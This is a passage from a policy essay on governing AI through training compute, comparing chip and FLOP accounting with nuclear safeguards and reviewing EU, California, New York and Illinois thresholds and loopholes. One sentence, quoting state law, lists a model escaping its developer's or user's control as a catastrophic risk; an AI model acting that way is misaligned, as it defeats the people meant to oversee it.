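Declarations below the inspection level show the authorities who works with the chemicals without requiring an inspection. Schedule 2 plants above that level are first inspected within a year of declaring, according to the NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*. The NACWC also sets minimum concentrations, so a mixture with less than 30% of a Schedule 2B chemical does not count. But a site that has produced any amount of a Schedule 2 chemical for weapons since 1946 must declare it.

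Some declarations cover planned production. UKNA's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), guidance from the British authority, requires a declaration from any site that expects to make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the coming year. Belfield's proposed duty to announce a large training run before it starts works the same way.

The bottom row of the table, which covers factories that make ordinary organic chemicals, is the closest to AI. Inspectors visit these factories because the same equipment could make forbidden chemicals. A data centre poses the same problem, since the operator can change what it produces without changing the building. But a chemical regulator can name a forbidden molecule and test for it, whereas nobody has an equivalent test for a forbidden computation.

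### Chips against uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare the two production chains. Uranium goes from ore to a concentrate called yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into reactor fuel or bomb material. Raw materials become chips, which developers use to train a model that is above or below some level of capability. They acknowledge in a footnote that the match is inexact, because training processes data, not chips. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, one of the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant.

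This weakens the analogy considerably, because material accountancy tracks the mass of uranium, and data has no mass. Controls on nuclear equipment are the better precedent. Governments have watched enrichment capacity closely because it determines *breakout time*, the time a country would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon.

Breakout time has an equivalent in computing. A cluster with a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, running at 30% of that peak, would take about 39 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. An inspector visiting monthly would find the run in progress. A cluster ten times as large would finish in under four days, and the same inspector would probably miss it.

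Chips do better than nuclear equipment on *concentration of supply*. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking have only one supplier. This advantage may not last because, as Sastry and colleagues note, US export controls give other countries a reason to build a supply chain without American parts.

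Enrichment plants and leading AI clusters both cost so much that few organisations can build them. Belfield expects a leading training run in 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment.

As *objects to count*, chips are easier than plutonium. They are separate items, like fuel assemblies, so the discrepancy in a chip inventory should be zero. The IAEA's sampling formula shows how little work the random audits that Belfield proposes could take. If a store lists *N* items, *D* of them are missing and inspectors accept a probability β of finding nothing wrong, they need to examine

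*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*))

items. For 10,000 chips with 100 missing, a 90% chance of discovery takes only 228 checks. This assumes that nobody can forge a chip's identity and that the list was complete to begin with, and governments have no such list of the chips that companies sold before any registry existed.

Chips are harder to find than uranium once they are missing from official records. They are not radioactive, so border detectors cannot pick them out, and many of the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods rely on matching radiation to the precise chemical properties of uranium or plutonium. The agency can also wipe a surface with a cloth and analyse particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which can reveal what a plant has been processing, but computing leaves no comparable particles.

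Computing operations are also hard to account for because they can't be measured afterwards, as material can. Plutonium that entered a plant must still be there, have left, or have decayed, so inspectors can draw up a material balance. An hour of computing time passes whether or not anyone uses it. Inspectors could compare a cluster's capacity with its declared work and idle time, but they would need trustworthy logs of both.

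The two cases differ more in their *legitimate uses*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes computing power as having "a much more dual-use nature than fissile materials", meaning that its civilian and dangerous uses overlap more. Enrichment gives nuclear inspectors a dividing line, because uranium enriched below 20% needs further processing before it can go into a bomb. An advanced AI chip can switch from serving a chatbot to training a dangerous model without alteration. Finding 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in an unexpected place is serious, whereas 25,000 chips may just belong to a growing company.

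Unlike chips, nuclear material does not become obsolete on any timescale that matters to policy. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while a new generation of chips supersedes the last within a few years. Leaks of chips therefore have less lasting effects, because a buyer who smuggles in one large batch and then loses access will fall behind competitors who keep upgrading. But the old chips still run at their original speed, so obsolescence does little to stop a buyer who only wants to match an older model.

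The most important difference for counting is how the amount needed changes over time. The IAEA gave the same significant quantities for nuclear material in 2001 and 2022, but the compute needed to train AI to a given capability falls threefold every year at the low end of published estimates. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell at that rate, 8 kilograms would become less than 100 grams in four years, and Rokkasho's measurement problem would be about eighty times worse. A compute threshold would have to account for a similar decline, and lowering it each year would bring in many more harmless users.

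Finally, a trained model can be copied. Knowing how to design a nuclear weapon has rarely been enough to build one, because the builder still needs the material, but anyone can use a published model without having to train it. Theft is also harder to detect. Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves the plant with 8 kilograms less, whereas copying a model removes neither the original nor any chips, so even a perfect chip inventory would show no loss.

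### An atomic agency for AI

Some supporters of compute governance want to copy the nuclear institutions as well as the accounting. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would share the benefits of AI and monitor compliance with safety rules. It would grow out of the national AI safety institutes that several governments had set up by 2024. The institutes would first test leading models, then agree on safeguards through international summits, and only later monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres.

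A second agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would give countries a reason to join. A country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its system of AI regulation. Belfield expects this to take years or decades and notes that the nuclear regime took decades too.

Sastry and colleagues draw a more urgent lesson from the same history, which is that AI controls should be in place earlier, before the weights of dangerous models are widely available. They cite Stewart's (2023) account of how nuclear controls developed through a series of crises and ended up as a patchwork instead of a single coherent standard. They also see a useful precedent in the "information barriers" that arms-control researchers developed to let an inspector confirm that a warhead complies with an agreement without learning its design. AI developers want similar protection for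 their models.

The chip-for-inspection bargain puts pressure on importers, so it is weakest with the countries that matter most, which make their own chips or control the export of everyone else's. The nuclear regime has a similar gap. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA's conclusions about China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States covered only material in selected facilities, under voluntary agreements that also let these countries withdraw material. An AI agency with the same exemptions would let the United States and China choose which data centres inspectors could see.

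Governments may also be less willing to accept limits on AI than on nuclear material. Cankaya and colleagues point out that states regard advanced AI as both a strategic asset and a source of economic growth, and that people disagree about whether a country can safely hold back on its own. Under non-proliferation, most countries were expected to give up nuclear weapons but could keep nuclear power. A limit on large training runs could also deprive them of some of AI's civilian benefits.

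Better measurement would not settle these disputes. In the Tokai fuel factory case, the inspectors knew there was a discrepancy and how to resolve it, but the operator refused while the matter stayed private. An AI agency that found 5,000 chips missing would also need somebody willing to act on that finding.

### How much weight the nuclear record can bear

Sastry and colleagues call the nuclear regime a "proof of concept" for governing a sought-after technology worldwide. They cite the small number of nuclear-armed states and the absence of nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years, but acknowledge that North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the regime.

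The record shows that most governments will let foreign inspectors into valuable industrial sites, and keep doing so for decades, if they get something in return. That was reasonable to doubt before the regime existed. A chip inspectorate could also adopt, with modest changes, methods the regime has already tested, including seals, random sampling and separate thresholds for declaration and inspection.

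The absence of nuclear terrorism is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the yearly chance of an attack had been nearly 4%, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none in 80 years. It is also unclear whether safeguards prevented attacks. Lyman notes that the IAEA has no formal authority over terrorist groups, since each state is responsible for guarding against them, and the difficulty of making a bomb presumably stopped some people without any inspections. The spread of weapons to states is a fairer test of the agency, but alliances, threats and cost also affected those decisions, and we can't observe what would have happened without inspections.

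The IAEA based its expected errors on operating experience at each type of plant in the 1970s, and its significant quantities on what a bomb requires. A compute regime would need its own numbers for how accurately people can count chips and operations, and for how much compute a dangerous model takes. Nuclear history cannot supply these, so somebody would have to establish them by studying chips and models.

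## How computing power is counted

Developers and outside researchers estimate the compute used to train a model either from the model and the amount of data it processed, or from the chips and how long they ran. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, describes both methods in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*.

### Counting from the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training adds a pass backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

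*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, counting a token again each time the developer reuses it. In an example from the European Commission (2025), a developer trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so *D* was about 10 trillion.

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how much computation training took. Another of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, while one with only 600 million took 1.3 × 10²³ because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

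Meta's Llama 3.1-405B makes a good test case. It dates from 2024 and is no longer near the frontier, but Meta documented it unusually well. It has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

*C* ≈ 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is also the total that Meta published. The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones in the same passage. For Llama's usual training passages of 8,192 tokens this adds only about 4%. It grows with the length of the passage, though, and in a model of this design it would match everything else at around 200,000 tokens.

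### Counting from the chips

The second method multiplies the number of chips (*N*) by the time they ran in seconds (*T*), their peak speed (*H*) and their utilisation (*U*), which is the share of peak speed they achieved:

*C* = *N* × *T* × *H* × *U*

Meta reported 30.84 million H100 chip-hours. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, so at full speed those hours would have produced 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing Meta's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by this gives a utilisation of about 35%.

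That figure is believable. Meta measured 38–43% of peak speed while the run was going. It counted 466 interruptions in a 54-day period, but the cluster was training effectively more than 90% of the time. Running at 40% of peak speed for 90% of the hours averages 36% of peak.

This cross-check is weaker than it looks, because both sets of figures come from Meta. It also would not have revealed Meta misreporting its token count by about 15% in either direction, because a utilisation of 30% or 40% would have seemed just as ordinary.

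Someone who knew only the chip-hours would have to guess the utilisation. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for language models, though they are unsure of the best figure. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples. For Llama, the resulting estimates are 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 13% too low, and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 45% too high.

Using the wrong peak speed can cause a bigger mistake. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and Nvidia also advertises speeds that are double these for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. Choosing the wrong line of the data sheet therefore doubles or quadruples the estimate. Epoch AI uses the speed for the actual number format when it knows it, and otherwise assumes the most likely format.

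### Rating a chip

Export controls apply before anyone has trained anything, so they need a measure of the chip itself. The American rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and the time saved by skipping zeros doesn't count. For an H100 at 16 bits:

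TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

At 8 bits the chip does 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 gives practically the same result. The measure includes bit length because the same chip would otherwise have a different rating for each number format. If the formats give different products, the highest one counts.

The same method gives an A100 a TPP of 4,992, or about 0.32 H100-equivalents. Current American rules include a limit of 12 million TPP, which corresponds to about 760 H100s.

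TPP measures only arithmetic. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within American limits on sales to China. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, or 15% of an H100's, but it can move 4 terabytes a second to and from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Generating text often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so the H20 is much better at running a chatbot than one would expect from its TPP.

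### Speed limits and totals

TPP and FLOP/s both describe what chips could do. To find out how long a set of chips would take to reach a given total, the hardware formula can be turned round:

*T* = *C* / (*N* × *H* × *U*)

Meta trained Llama on up to 16,384 H100s, with a combined peak speed of 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That is about a sixth of the 10²⁰ FLOP/s at which the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report a cluster. The order also set a threshold for models of 10²⁶ operations used in training, which the same machines would have passed in about seven months at 35% utilisation. A cluster seven times as large would have exceeded the speed threshold even if it only answered chatbot queries, which don't count towards the training threshold.

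An inspector can check a limit on a cluster's computing speed by counting chips, but a developer may be able to avoid the limit by using several smaller clusters or slow connections. Ansari notes that the American order covered only clusters with networking above 100 gigabits per second. A limit on total work still applies when a developer moves a model from one site to another, and the total can keep rising as long as the developer continues training.

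Converting TPP into total work also requires the bit length. Chips totalling 12 million TPP have a peak speed of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 16 bits. At 35% utilisation, they would take 4.4 days to perform 10²³ FLOP and 441 days to perform 10²⁵. With 8-bit numbers and the same utilisation, they would take half as long.

### What belongs in the total

To use either formula, someone must first decide which computation to include. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines for the EU's AI Act that cover this question. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

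The Commission uses a narrow count of compute for one threshold and a broad count for another. To decide whether a model is "general-purpose", for which the indicative threshold is 10²³ FLOP, a developer counts only the compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. For the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer counts cumulative compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the 10²³ threshold at the end of July 2026.

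*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a stricter standard. It would count all the compute a developer uses on the way to the finished system, except compute used only to reduce risks to society. It would also exclude the compute used to create free public resources.

| Compute spent on | European Commission, broad count | Casper and colleagues |
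|---|---|---|
| Further training to make the model more capable | Included | Included |
| Generating private training data, including rejected samples | Included | Included |
| Training a private "teacher" whose answers the new model learns from | Left out | Included |
| Training a separate model to score the new model's answers | Left out | Included |
| Exploratory experiments and abandoned branches | Left out if only people learn from them | Included if part of the project |
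| Repeating calculations to save memory | Left out | Included |
| Training that only makes the model safer | Included | Left out, if the developer can justify it |
| Safety tests | Left out | Left out |
| Someone else's open model, used as a starting point | Included | Left out |

*Reinforcement learning* is the hardest activity to classify. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The annex to the Commission's guidelines does not name reinforcement learning. The computing power used to update the model clearly counts. Under the broad rule, the computing power used to generate the attempts should count too, since the model could not have improved without them, but a developer could argue that the narrow rule excludes it.

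Leaving generation out of the count could make a large difference. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes six. If a developer generates ten attempts of equal length and learns from only one, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for every six spent on learning, so counting only the learning would miss 77% of the compute.

Heim and Koessler would have avoided the problem by counting only pre-training, the main run on a large body of data. They argued that the known scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, that later training used comparatively little compute, and that measuring later training would be impractical as other companies repeatedly adapted the model. They found one exception on size, a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training. The argument about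 size is weaker now, because xAI announced in July 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning on its Grok 4 model "at pretraining scale".

*Synthetic data* is training material that a model has generated. Under the Commission's broad rule, a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the computing power used for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those ten. Synthetic data that anyone can access is exempt, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other public material. A developer could therefore publish a data set that took a lot of computing power to generate, then train on it without counting that computing power. Casper and colleagues propose a similar exemption but suggest still counting resources that the developer itself released recently, for instance in the six months before the project began.

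*Failed runs* matter because developers try many things that don't work. The Commission doesn't count experiments that only taught the staff something. Casper and colleagues think this kind of exclusion is too easy to abuse, since a developer could label much of its work as exploration. But counting every failure weakens the connection between compute and capability. If two companies produced identical models but one wasted half its computing time, that company would report twice as much compute as the other. Casper and colleagues accept that some grey areas are unavoidable, because no company's research divides neatly between products.

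The exemption for repeated calculations can be as large as the Commission's margin of error. Training normally stores intermediate results from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. A developer short of memory can discard them and calculate them again, which at worst adds another forward pass and raises the work from six operations per parameter to eight. The chips would then perform a third more operations than the developer has to declare. Ansari reports that H100s contain counters that track floating-point operations. An inspector who read those counters would have to correct for the repeated work before concluding that the developer had lied.

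### Distillation

Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger one. The new model can become nearly as capable with much less training. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. Its developer partly distilled it from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, but the $6 million did not include the cost of training R1.

Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a teacher model that it never releases, then 5 × 10²⁴ to train a public model that imitates it. Under the Commission's final guidelines, the public model falls below the threshold for systemic risk, because the company must count the compute the teacher used to generate private training data but not the compute used to train the teacher. This is closer to the industry's position than the Commission's earlier draft, which Casper and colleagues had praised for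 including the teacher. They had criticised a 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for leaving it out.

The teacher model may still be covered. The Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A regulator could argue that producing a commercial model is such a process, although the guidelines do not include this example.

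There is also a reasonable case for excluding the teacher's computing power. One teacher can produce dozens of students, some small enough to run on a phone, and adding the teacher's full total to each would make them all look like frontier models. Counting only a share toward each student would be fairer, but there is no obvious way to calculate that share. Casper and colleagues are more worried about a company that builds a single student to avoid the rules, and in that case the exclusion is a serious gap.

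### Training someone else's model further

Fine-tuning another firm's model usually takes far less compute than developing it, and the European Commission doesn't want every small adaptation to bring legal duties. A company that fine-tunes a model becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens "only in exceptional circumstances".

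The rule is relative because adapting a large model takes more compute than adapting a small one with the same data. But it sets a very high bar for large models. For Llama 3.1-405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. If the adapting company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the bar for a model with systemic risk falls to a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company adapting a model this large is therefore better off knowing how much compute the original training used.

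*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes adding fine-tuning to a model's total compute if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or across several. The paper puts the cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations at about $100 million, so at that scale the rule would affect only organisations able to spend more than $15 million on fine-tuning.

Any such cut-off treats some models with equal total compute differently. A model with 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of initial training and 1.4 × 10²⁵ of fine-tuning would cross a threshold of 10²⁶, because the fine-tuning is 16% of the initial training and would be counted. A model with 9.0 × 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁵ has the same total but would stay below the threshold, because its fine-tuning is only 13% and would be ignored.

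The Commission's final guidelines apply a simpler rule to a company's further work on its own model. They treat the model as the same one from the start of pre-training through all later updates, so a developer cannot restart the count by renaming an update. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) had proposed treating a heavily modified model as a new one.

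### Low-precision arithmetic

Developers increasingly train with numbers that have fewer bits, because chips can process more of them per second. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its bit length. The number format therefore doesn't affect a count calculated from the model, and a developer needn't keep separate totals for the parts of a run that used different formats.

The disadvantage of counting all operations equally is that a FLOP does not represent a fixed amount of hardware. On an H100, 10²⁵ operations at 8 bits take about half as long as at 16 bits, if utilisation stays the same. TPP avoids this by weighting operations by their bit length, but a weighted total would halve the declared compute of a model trained at 8 bits instead of 16, even if the model were just as capable. The equal count is probably better for a rule about models, and the weighted one for a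 rule about chips.

### A model just below the line

DeepSeek describes its V4-Pro as a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters to process each token. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens.

Only the active parameters belong in the formula, because the others do no arithmetic for that token. The AI Office's draft said so explicitly. The final guidelines offer the six-operations formula only for "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part, but their more general method of counting the operations in each pass gives the same answer:

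6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (32 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters would have made the result about 33 times too high. The correct figure is 6% below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵, and several things could close that gap.

DeepSeek gives the token count as "more than 32T". At 34 trillion tokens, pre-training alone would reach the threshold. If the count was only 32 trillion, reinforcement learning could make up the difference. If DeepSeek trained the model on every attempt, each token would take eight operations per active parameter, two to generate it and six to learn from it, and 1.5 trillion of these tokens would be enough.

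It is less clear whether the later training counts. DeepSeek first trained separate experts for different subjects, partly through reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into a single model. Because the experts were in effect teachers, DeepSeek could argue that their training is exempt, as the Commission leaves out the training of models used for distillation. Under the general rule, the training would count because it contributed to the final model's capabilities. The specific exemption would probably take precedence, but the Commission has not published an example of such a case. If the experts' extra training took a tenth as much compute as pre-training (an invented figure), including it would bring the total to 1.03 × 10²⁵, while leaving it out would keep the model below the threshold.

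The Commission also allows for error by letting developers use any method they believe to be accurate within 30% of the figure they report. An estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁴ could therefore mean a true total anywhere from 6.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵. If the reported total is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the true total could be on either side of the threshold.

A margin of 30 per cent is sensible for an estimate made before training. The Commission expects companies to estimate their total computing power before pre-training starts, to notify it within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold, and otherwise to keep monitoring their use. Developers can't give an exact figure at that stage because planned runs change. But the same margin applies after training, when developers have their own logs and could estimate the total much more accurately.

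### What a developer has to show

A developer that notifies the Commission gives its total to two significant figures and describes how it arrived at that figure, including any approximations. Casper and colleagues want an auditable, itemised report in which the developer explains the purpose of each activity, shows the calculation and justifies any exemption. This detail matters more than a more precise total because it would let a regulator see that a company had classed a large teacher model or a long series of experiments as exempt, and challenge that choice.

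Casper and colleagues also propose separate thresholds for compute and money, either of which could trigger a duty. A company that pays people to write its training data spends a lot of money but uses no compute on the data, while one that generates the data with a model does the opposite. A company can also buy answers from another firm's model without learning how much compute they took, but the invoice still shows what it paid. Having both thresholds would make it harder to avoid the rules by substituting money for compute or compute for money. It would also mean more paperwork, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed reports give the regulator sensitive information.

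They propose that standards bodies review the rules every three to six months because these methods change quickly. The Commission has promised to revise its guidelines when necessary but has given no timetable. A fixed schedule would help the rules keep up with techniques such as reinforcement learning, but developers plan large runs many months ahead and would need to know which version of the rules applied.

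### How well outsiders can estimate

An outsider's estimate depends on how much the developer has published. DeepSeek has published V4-Pro's parameters, so anyone can download and count them. Outsiders can't count the training tokens that way, so they have to rely on DeepSeek's figure for that half of the calculation.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that developers often don't report training compute directly, so the institute estimates it and records how confident it is in each figure. Its database labels an estimate "confident" if the true value should lie within a factor of three, "likely" if within a factor of ten and "speculative" if within a factor of thirty.

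Even the best of these grades is much looser than the Commission's 30%. A "confident" estimate for a model at 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would range from 3.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.8 × 10²⁵. Epoch could use that grade of estimate to place a model on one side of the 10²⁵ threshold only if the central figure were below about 3.3 × 10²⁴ or above 3 × 10²⁵.

These estimates are accurate enough to track long-term growth. Heim and Koessler cite growth in training compute of about four times a year since 2010. At that rate, an error of a factor of three equals less than ten months of growth, and a factor of thirty equals about two and a half years. A historian of AI could accept the first error and perhaps the second, but a regulator could not rely on an estimate with either error to fine a company for failing to declare a model.

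Outsiders and regulators may also count different things. Epoch describes the usual measure as the operations needed to train the final version of a system, while the Commission's broad count includes operations used to generate private synthetic data and rejected samples. An accurate outside estimate could therefore be lower than the figure the law requires.

For the closed frontier models of 2026, no outside estimate with a stated range of error appears to have been published. Their developers generally keep the number of parameters, tokens and chip-hours secret. Researchers can still try to work backwards from the size of a company's data centres, but the uncertainties multiply. Suppose an outsider knows that a company has 100,000 H100s. If the training run lasted between two and six months, used between a quarter and all of the chips, and ran at 30% to 45% utilisation, the highest estimate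 is 18 times the lowest:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Duration | 2 months | 6 months |
| Utilisation | 30% | 45% |
| Training compute | 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Both ends of this range are above 10²⁵, so even with such a poor estimate the Commission could conclude that the company should have notified it. To determine whether the model had passed 10²⁶, a regulator would need the developer's records and some way to check them.

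## Legal thresholds and the models they capture

Regulators who want to supervise only a few AI models need a rule for picking them out, and most have chosen training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies heavier duties to whoever exceeds it. Such rules are common in other fields of American law. The Federal Reserve gives extra scrutiny to banks with at least $250 billion in assets, and businesses with yearly revenue below $500,000 are exempt from some of the record-keeping that wage law requires.

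A threshold spares small firms the cost of compliance and lets a regulator with few experts spend their time where it is most likely to matter. But it imposes a sharp cutoff on risk that rises gradually, so two almost identical models can end up on opposite sides of it.

### Choosing what to measure

Bommasani and colleagues, whose report California's governor requested, sort thresholds by whether they measure the developer, the cost of building the model, the model's abilities, or its effect on the public. They first ask whether the measure fits the purpose of the law. Revenue or headcount can suit a law meant to protect start-ups, whereas a law against AI-assisted cyberattacks would do better to test whether models can find flaws in software. They then ask how early anyone can know the figure, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether an outsider can check it.

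| What is measured | Example | When the figure is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Revenue or number of staff | Every year | Small companies can build influential models |
| The cost of building | Training compute | Roughly, before training | Ignores how people will use the model |
| The model | Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | After training | Few tests that everyone trusts |
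| The impact | Number of users | After release | Developers of open models may not know it |

The best argument for basing legal thresholds on compute is that a developer knows before training how much a model will use. Belfield points out that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, which is too late if the model can do serious harm or somebody can steal it. A duty to secure the model during training, or to assess its risks beforehand, therefore has to depend on something known in advance. Revenue is also known in advance, but it describes the company rather than the model.

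Compute does less well on outside checking. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that hardly any companies may comply with a rule if they decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The laws below still depend largely on compute figures that developers report themselves.

### Thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers | Who can change the figure | Status in December 2026 |
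|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³, indicative | Basic duties for general-purpose models | European Commission, in its guidelines | In use |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Risk assessment, mitigation, reports of serious incidents | European Commission, under Article 51(3) | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the federal government | Nobody, since it no longer applies | Revoked January 2025 |
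| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency reports; safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | Legislature, which the Department of Technology may advise | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement | Legislature, on which a state office may press updates | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Much the same, plus yearly independent audits | Legislature, on which a state agency may press updates | Signed; disclosure statements from January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

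California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party*. These laws apply to any developer whose models people in the three states can use, so in practice they reach well beyond those states.

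The New York and Illinois laws share most of their definitions. Both address *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Harm from information already publicly available doesn't count.

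Any developer above 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report when it releases a model, covering details such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. It must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California allows 15 days for an ordinary incident report. Larger companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally.

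Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must have access to whatever material the audit reasonably requires. The audit checks whether the developer follows the safety rules. An auditor might notice a mistaken compute total, but developers that wrongly believe or claim they are below the threshold will not have hired an auditor, and those are the developers the state most needs to find.

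The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets modest penalties, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. That may be enough to get the paperwork published, since a large developer probably spends less than $1 million writing it. But keeping a serious incident quiet could be worth far more than $3 million to the developer. These penalties also apply only to large developers, although smaller ones above the compute threshold have duties too.

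None of the laws has a formula for changing its threshold. The European Commission can amend the 10²⁵ figure itself, but Ansari notes that the AI Act doesn't specify when or by how much. In New York and Illinois the figure is in the statute, so the legislature must vote to change it. The responsible agencies can recommend a change in their annual reports, first due in January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois.

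### Adding a revenue test

American legislators have repeatedly tried to combine compute thresholds with monetary ones. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a training cost of $100 million. The RAISE Act as first passed also defined covered developers by their spending on compute, and lawmakers then agreed to replace this with revenue of $500 million, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have covered any model that took either more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of compute.

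That "or" makes a law broader, because a model that passes either test is covered. The laws that passed use "and" for their heavier duties, which makes them narrower:

| | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of 10²⁶ or less | No duties | No duties |
| Compute above 10²⁶ | Short report on release, incident reports | Framework, risk summaries and the other full duties |

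Revenue is easier to check than compute, since companies already keep accounts for investors and tax authorities. New York and Illinois include affiliates' revenue, so a rich parent company cannot avoid the full duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

Revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do. Bommasani and colleagues advised against general tests of company size three months before California adopted one. They objected that a size test might cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI, and that it might miss a small developer with an influential model, such as China's DeepSeek. The compute threshold addresses only the first objection, because a bank with $50 billion in revenue has no duties unless it also trains a very large model.

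A hypothetical laboratory has raised $3 billion from investors but has no revenue. It trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses it only in-house, to speed up its own research. In Illinois or New York, its lack of revenue would exempt it from writing a safety framework and from sending the state summaries of the risks from internal use. It would not have to produce the short report either, because that is due when a developer releases a model. It would still have to report critical incidents and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. If it then launched a product and earned $600 million in revenue in 2028, the full duties would start in 2029, because the test is based on revenue in the previous calendar year.

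The revenue test does protect developers with little money from a heavy burden, which was presumably its purpose. Belfield argues that a compute threshold already does this, since anyone who can pay for a frontier training run can pay for compliance. At the rental prices Sastry and colleagues assumed, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $520 million, and a company spending that much on one model can afford to write a safety framework even if its revenue is low.

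### Lines that nobody may cross

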